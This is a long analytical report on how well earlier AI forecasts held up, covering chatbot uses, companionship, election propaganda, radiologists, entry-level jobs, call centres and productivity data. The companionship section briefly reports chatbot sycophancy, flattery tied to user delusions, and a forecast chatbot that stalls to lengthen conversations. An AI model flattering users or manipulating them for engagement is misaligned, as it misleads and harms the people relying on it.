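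These grades are rough, because Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Judges can also disagree about the same prediction. Spicer ranked the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive, but Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger ones, and Kokotajlo agreed.

The essay is also famous partly because its predictions turned out well. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop where he hoped others would write similar stories, and few people reread the ones that failed. The essay shows that someone in 2021 could foresee the main uses of chatbots, but not how a reader at the time could have picked the right story.

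### Companionship

Narayanan and Kapoor think the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did some harms of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. One such harm is "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop during long conversations with a chatbot.

Companionship appears rare when measured by messages. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages in the 2025 study, although a *Harvard Business Review* article that year had named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. That ranking came from posts on forums such as Reddit, where people are more likely to write about getting help with a divorce than with a spreadsheet.

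But surveys find that many people have used chatbots this way at least once. Gizmodo cites a Common Sense Media survey in which about a third of teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships, and another survey in which about half of adult users had sought "psychological support" from a chatbot.

Both kinds of figure could be right. Suppose 100 people send 3,000 messages a month in total, and 33 of them each send two messages about feeling lonely. Those 66 messages are only 2.2% of the total, although a third of the users have turned to the chatbot for comfort. The share would be the same if just two people had sent 33 such messages each, but those two might depend on the chatbot heavily. Anyone worried about emotional reliance needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and a share of messages can't show that. OpenAI Signals also excludes people under 18, and the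 surveys include chatbots designed as companions.

The labels add more uncertainty. In the Rutgers data, emotional support made up 20% of the conversations with health content, or about 4.4% of all conversations. That is more than twice the 1.9%, but the two figures use different definitions and units. A study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), checked an automatic classifier for "expressing" and found a precision of 0.35, meaning that only about a third of the conversations the classifier put in that category belonged there.

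Early data may also have made companionship look less important than it would become. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed individual users and found that they began with a narrow set of topics and gradually moved on to more sensitive ones, such as health and mental health. A study of only new users would have missed this shift.

Kokotajlo foresaw that people would use chatbots for companionship, and he correctly put it second to practical help. He also came close to foreseeing the problem of flattery. In his forecast for 2024, a company trains a chatbot to keep conversations going, finds that it stalls to make them longer, and quickly corrects the mistake. Flattery is harder to catch than stalling because many users like it, whereas stalling annoys people and the company hears about it.

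### Election manipulation

Kokotajlo, like many people, expected AI to be used to manipulate elections. He imagined foreign governments using language models to produce cheap propaganda, and campaigns training models on opinion polls to find the wording that most persuaded voters. He wrote that campaigns would do this a lot before "Harris' election" in 2024; Kamala Harris ran that year but lost.

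In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, lists propaganda among the essay's few misses. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this", because there had been some AI propaganda but less than he had feared. He said he was probably wrong about persuasion too.

Kokotajlo has "huge error bars" on the size of the effect, however, and thinks it could be negligible or as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed. The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, and social media companies share little of what they know. A company that wanted to influence its users would also avoid obvious bias. Kokotajlo pointed out that it backfired horribly when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began talking about "white genocide".

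A model may write a persuasive message, and a campaign may send it, without changing any votes. Collier noted that people rarely change their core political beliefs, whoever tries to persuade them. To train a chatbot to change views, a company would also have to measure whether each user had changed their mind, perhaps months later. Kokotajlo called this a substantial technical problem.

The Rutgers data cover the long run-up to the US midterm elections of November 2026. About 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law. More than half of those were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, while 43%, or a little over 3% of all conversations, were about society at large. Users asked for evidence or brought in an outside source in fewer than one political conversation in 150. When users disputed an answer, 80% of the time they were asserting a view they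 already held.

These habits could let a chatbot's mistakes or slant go unnoticed, but they also suggest that people who react to an answer are seldom looking for a reason to change their minds. The data end in June, so they can't show whether chatbots affected any votes in November. The evidence is strong against widespread, visible propaganda that splits the public into separate internets, but much weaker against small, hidden effects that could matter in a close race, which nobody has measured well.

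### Does skill at forecasting technology carry over?

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, December 2026) argues that people who forecast AI's capabilities well have no comparable record on politics, the economy or culture. Nardo thinks their "alpha" (investors' slang for an advantage over the market) came from taking measured trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. They can't use such trends to predict whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whom voters will blame for lost jobs. Nardo thinks questions like these will increasingly determine how AI turns out.

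The main evidence is *What 2026 looks like*, which was right about most of its technical claims but wrong about most of its political and cultural ones. Nardo adds that *AI 2027* was roughly on track technically but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026. "Roughly on track" is generous, since Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 was slower than predicted.

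Nardo lists four misses in the 2021 essay: propaganda, the divided internet, censorship and political persuasion. All four belong to one storyline, in which companies and parties use AI to control what people read. Kokotajlo told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to favour the left openly and to moderate content accordingly, and that he had expected this to continue. Instead it went out of fashion, and some companies switched sides. The four misses therefore came largely from one mistake. Several of the technical successes also share a cause, because each was the obvious next step if language models kept improving.

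The line between technical and other predictions is also less clear than Nardo suggests. Nardo counts Kokotajlo's predictions of AI assistants and of chatbots talking about their feelings as mostly technical successes, but the first depended on people wanting assistants and the second is at least partly about culture. Kokotajlo also did well at predicting what people would use chatbots for. His record looks better on what individuals would choose to do with a helpful program than on what companies, parties and governments would do with it. That pattern would explain why he foresaw the cover letters and not the failure of the propaganda story, but it comes from a single essay, where patterns are easy to find in hindsight.

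Nardo also argues that forecasts are becoming less precise. *What 2026 looks like* told a single story five years ahead. *AI 2027* took a team months to write and looked only about two years ahead, but it gave a wide range of dates and two endings. Nardo blames the growing importance of politics. Kokotajlo gave Collier another reason: *AI 2027* covers more technological transitions, including an intelligence explosion. Much of the disagreement about its dates concerns how fast AI can improve itself, so politics can't be the whole explanation.

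### Predictions that nobody can score

Kokotajlo wrote that "many people start treating chatbots as friends", and he could claim success whether the figure was 2% of users or 50%. Most forecasts of use are similarly vague and don't give both a number and a date, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them, as people can for forecasts of benchmark results.

Putting a number in a forecast wouldn't be enough to make it checkable, because companies revise their data. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work by June 2025. For the new version of Signals, OpenAI increased the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and recalculated the earlier months. The new series puts the non-work share at 67.8% for September 2026. A 2024 forecast that this share would be at least 70% in September 2026 would be wrong by the new series, even though the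 original study had reported a share above 70% fifteen months earlier.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by specifying in advance which data will be used and how they will be sorted. OpenAI publishes the instructions it gives to its classifier, so researchers with their own conversations, such as the Rutgers team, could apply the same instructions every year. A forecaster might then predict that, among American adults who share their conversations, the proportion who seek emotional support from ChatGPT at least once a week will double between 2026 and 2028. Counting people instead of messages would also show whether reliance on chatbots was spreading or just deepening among a few.

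## Have the predicted effects on jobs and output appeared?

Several famous forecasts about jobs include both a number and a date, unlike most forecasts of use, and enough time has passed to check at least part of them.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic quotes him saying that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction, which was about capability, from his advice, which made sense only if hospitals would also adopt the software quickly and then need fewer radiologists.

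Ten years later, radiologists are doing well. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Radiologists in the US earned an average salary of $571,000 that year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The trainee doctor knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

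Hinton's prediction about capability held up better than his advice. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by AI. Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 under ordinary screening, without more false alarms. So on one large and well-defined task, AI with fewer human readings beat the usual method within the ten years Hinton allowed. The trial didn't test AI working alone or the rest of a radiologist's job.

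Hinton has since admitted that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and misjudged the speed of change, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thinks he was right about the direction, because AI makes radiologists more efficient and accurate. In a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he recalled predicting that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" in about five years. That forecast was about adoption, and it failed much more clearly than the one he made on stage.

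Even fast adoption might not have reduced the number of radiologists. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, quotes the economist Ilian Mihov, who thinks hospitals want more radiologists because each one can now handle far more images. Hospitals may have needed more of them anyway, as populations age. Either way, the advice wrongly assumed that the amount of scanning would stay fixed and that radiologists only read scans. The case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's slow view well, because a successful trial came long before any large change in the profession.

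### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, based on features such as how much originality, persuasion or dexterity the work needs. The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations where that probability was above 70%. Frey and Osborne thought computers could take over these jobs in perhaps a decade or two, but said they weren't estimating how many would disappear.

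Many people quoted the figure as a forecast of job losses anyway. That forecast has been wrong so far, since American employers had about 20 million more jobs in 2025 than in 2013. The figure is harder to judge as a forecast of capability, partly because two decades won't have passed until 2033. The model was also too cautious about some jobs. It put the chance of automation at 99% for telemarketers and about 4% for writers, but writing was among the first things that language models did well. That mistake supports the view that people struggle to foresee what a technology will be used for.

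Frey and Osborne also scored whole occupations, as if everyone with the same job title did the same work. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of what individual workers do and estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. They found that most people in occupations rated automatable spent part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with other people.

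### Amodei on code and entry-level work

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. The AI Forecast Ledger counts the first prediction as a failure. Amodei seems to have been wrong mainly about the speed of adoption, since AI was writing most of Google's production code by October 2026. For companies like Google, he was probably off by a year or two rather than decades.

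Even if a forecast about code is correct, we can infer little from it about programmers' jobs. Suppose a programmer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code. If AI takes over all of it, 28 hours of meetings, reviews and decisions remain, and checking the AI's code adds to them. The company could do the same work with at most 30% fewer programmers, or keep them all and build more software.

Amodei's second forecast, made in May 2025, was that AI could wipe out roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). Nobody can judge the forecast until 2030, and the word "could" will make it hard to judge even then. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now than it has.

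### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence on entry-level work comes from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, sorted occupations by how exposed they are to AI and followed employment in each after ChatGPT's release. By June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Roughly half of this gap comes from growth in the other jobs.

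The gap was 15% in July 2025, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and in those that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained jobs in occupations that rely more on practice.

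Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for higher interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

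Critics have concentrated on the timing. Morgan Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. A study by Tucker found that firms hired fewer young workers after ChatGPT's release, but *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cautions that some of the decline may have started earlier. Imas thinks models weren't good enough to affect jobs in 2022, and expects the AI explanation to prove right with a starting date closer to 2024. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers within the same firm, they also first find a statistically significant link in 2024.

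Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no detectable effect in Denmark, where they linked surveys of chatbot use to the official records of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. They could rule out changes of more than 2% in average pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire fewer young people either. But these results run only to the end of 2024, and the American gap has widened since.

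More recently, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at Americans aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump from earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one didn't change the result. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café contributes to the payroll gap without being unemployed.

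AI probably explains part of the 19% gap, but nobody knows how much. Even if AI explains all of it, change would have to be much faster for Amodei's forecast to come true. The gap widened by four percentage points in eleven months. At that rate it would reach about 36% by May 2030, and only in the most exposed occupations. An effect on hiring less than four years after ChatGPT would favour the view that AI repeats the old pattern faster. Experienced workers would also have to start losing their jobs for the evidence to favour the view that AI differs in kind.

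### Call centres

Altman has also said that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). The work consists largely of conversations that follow written procedures, so if AI replaces whole jobs anywhere, call centres should be among the first places.

Call-centre employment has started to fall. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put the number of call-centre workers worldwide at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarters since 2009, only the latest eight had fewer workers than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release they have stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing. Half of the workers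 who leave call centres there move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

Evidence from the Philippines seems to contradict this. The country's contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is helping the overseas industry expand.

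Companies may be moving work from rich countries to cheaper ones, which would explain growth in the Philippines and decline elsewhere. But moving jobs would leave the world total about the same, so something else must also be reducing the total. The two figures also differ in coverage, since the Philippine one includes business services other than call centres and ends in 2025, while Revelio Labs found the steepest worldwide fall in its most recent quarter.

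The Philippine industry has also cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million, a figure that covers information technology as well, to at most 2.14 million. The cut is not clear evidence of a retreat because of AI, since the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year. The new one requires about 4%, close to the 3.7% achieved in 2025.

In the study that McAfee also cites, an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more issues per hour. If every call centre made that gain and the number of issues stayed the same, the industry would need about 13% fewer workers, since 1 ÷ 1.15 is 0.87. The actual worldwide fall is less than half of that, so either many call centres haven't made the gain or customers are asking for more help. So far this looks like a modest saving on tasks that is spreading gradually. The saving could still become much larger. The head of TaskUs,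 a large operator, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%.

### Did productivity take off in 2025?

These effects are too small or too local to appear clearly in national totals. In June 2026 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This was much easier to predict than benchmark results, because both people who thought AI would never matter much and people who expected it to transform the economy in the 2030s would have been right.

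Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist behind the J-curve, thinks the effect on output is now visible. In February 2026 the US government cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, although output had kept growing. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He took this as the start of the "harvest phase", the upturn of the J-curve, but warned that confirming the trend would take several more periods of growth.

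The revision accounts for little of the 2.7%, because removing 403,000 jobs from nearly 160 million raises output per worker by only about 0.25%. Later data have roughly supported Brynjolfsson's figure. In March 2026 Jason Furman, a former White House economist who had been sceptical, calculated from revised statistics that output per hour had grown by 2.8% over the past year and by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. The 2.2% average puts Brynjolfsson well ahead in his bet with Robert Gordon, because growth would have to average less than about 1.2% a year from 2026 to 2029 for the whole decade's average to fall below 1.8%. Mihov said in July that growth had already slowed in 2026.

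Economists disagree more about what caused the productivity gains than about their size. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the gains mainly to firms that kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021. If a firm kept 110 people for work that needed 100, output per worker would rise by 10% when the extra ten left, without any new technology.

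The figures fit this explanation quite well. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% a year since 2022, but output grew hardly any faster. Firms added fewer hours of work instead. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% to 5% a year. After 2022, growth in hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus labour. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries slowed their growth in hours or which became more productive. The industry data end in 2024, so they can't rule out an effect of AI in 2025.

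CSIS also cites a measure of total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard people and machines are worked, that grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. A figure near zero would be unsurprising during the dip of a J-curve, but in the harvest phase the statistics should overstate productivity growth. The figure is therefore stronger evidence against Brynjolfsson's claim that the harvest has begun than against the J-curve itself.

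Another objection is that the growth came from building data centres, not from using AI. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* calls this perhaps Brynjolfsson's "most obvious oversight". The site also notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to test how much the construction boom matters. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output. The boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices. This spending also creates work, so its effect on output per hour should be even smaller, and it can't explain most of the 2.7%.

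Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread, although they expect AI to have large effects eventually.

Furman thinks AI is raising productivity a little. In July he told Feng that it might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Output per hour grew by roughly 14% over that period, so AI would account for about one-thirtieth of the growth. In November he described the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". He forecasts that AI will help raise productivity growth from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, which would be a large change but far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

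If AI had caused most of the growth in 2025, that would strongly support the view that it is following the same pattern as electricity, but faster. A contribution as small as Furman's estimate fits the slow view and the modest view just as well. This uncertainty matters for the federal budget because the Congressional Budget Office has already included a boost from AI in its forecasts. CSIS estimates that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if the recent gains prove temporary.

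### What happens inside firms

Most firms still report little effect from AI on profit, employment or productivity. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The share among all firms is probably lower, because McKinsey's sample includes many large corporations. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

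Executives may also overestimate their gains from AI. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that American executives perceived larger gains than their firms' figures showed. According to Imas, the gains implied by revenue in 2025 were about 0.8% in finance and highly skilled services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skilled services. In a small experiment by METR, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, but afterwards believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

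The share of companies with higher profits has stayed flat, but this doesn't refute the J-curve, which predicts a disappointing period. Better evidence would come from firms that adopted AI early enough to have finished reorganising. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, looked for such firms in Census Bureau data on American manufacturing. Firms that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, and older firms lost the most. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others.

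The J-curve predicts this pattern of early losses and later gains, and the losses make it hard to argue that only successful firms buy AI. But the later gains appear among early adopters that survived, which leaves out firms that adopted AI and closed. The study is also limited to AI in factories, mostly from before ChatGPT. An office chatbot may need much less reorganisation than a system that inspects parts on a production line.

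European firms show less sign of a dip. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues studied more than 12,000 of them from 2019 to 2024 and estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% on average, without reducing employment. Firms that spent more on training gained much more. The training result supports the theory's claim about complementary investment, but the average gain suggests that some firms can avoid an initial loss.

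Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they are paying people to work out how to use AI, most haven't used it much, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a lot. If he is right, the national average hides a few firms that are well ahead, and how quickly others can copy them matters more than the average.

### What would tell the five views apart

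The views make different predictions about the next several years.

| View of AI | Output per hour by the early 2030s | Inside firms |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, as electricity was | little change due to AI | few have reorganised, even where models are good enough |
| The same pattern, but faster | a clear and lasting rise in growth | firms that reorganised early pull ahead before 2030 |
| A modest, one-time gain | a small rise, then the old growth rate | gains stay close to the savings on single tasks |
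| Different in kind | growth keeps speeding up | AI replaces experienced staff as well as beginners |
| Uses can't be foreseen | no prediction | the largest gains come from uses that earlier lists of tasks left out |

Economists could soon test whether surplus labour explains the recent growth in output per hour. If it does, that growth should slow once firms have shed their extra workers and resume normal hiring. If AI explains it, growth should stay high while hours rise. CSIS's comparison of industries would also be much more informative with data from 2025 and 2026. If the industries that use AI most still hadn't gained more than others, Brynjolfsson's account of 2025 would be hard to defend.

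The most useful data on jobs would record when each firm began using AI and whom it hired afterwards. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger looked for such evidence in the résumés of 62 million American workers. They identified firms that had advertised for people to introduce generative AI. They found that these firms then employed fewer junior staff than other firms did, mainly because they hired fewer, while the number of senior staff hardly changed. But firms that advertise for such people may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. Comparing offices within one firm would be fairer, if the firm introduced AI in some of them a year before the others for reasons unrelated to staffing.

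The slow view and the modest view will be the hardest to tell apart, because both predict small effects in the 2020s. Their predictions differ only after most firms have reorganised around AI. Productivity growth would then rise under the slow view, as it did in American factories in the 1920s, while under the modest view most of the gain would already have arrived.
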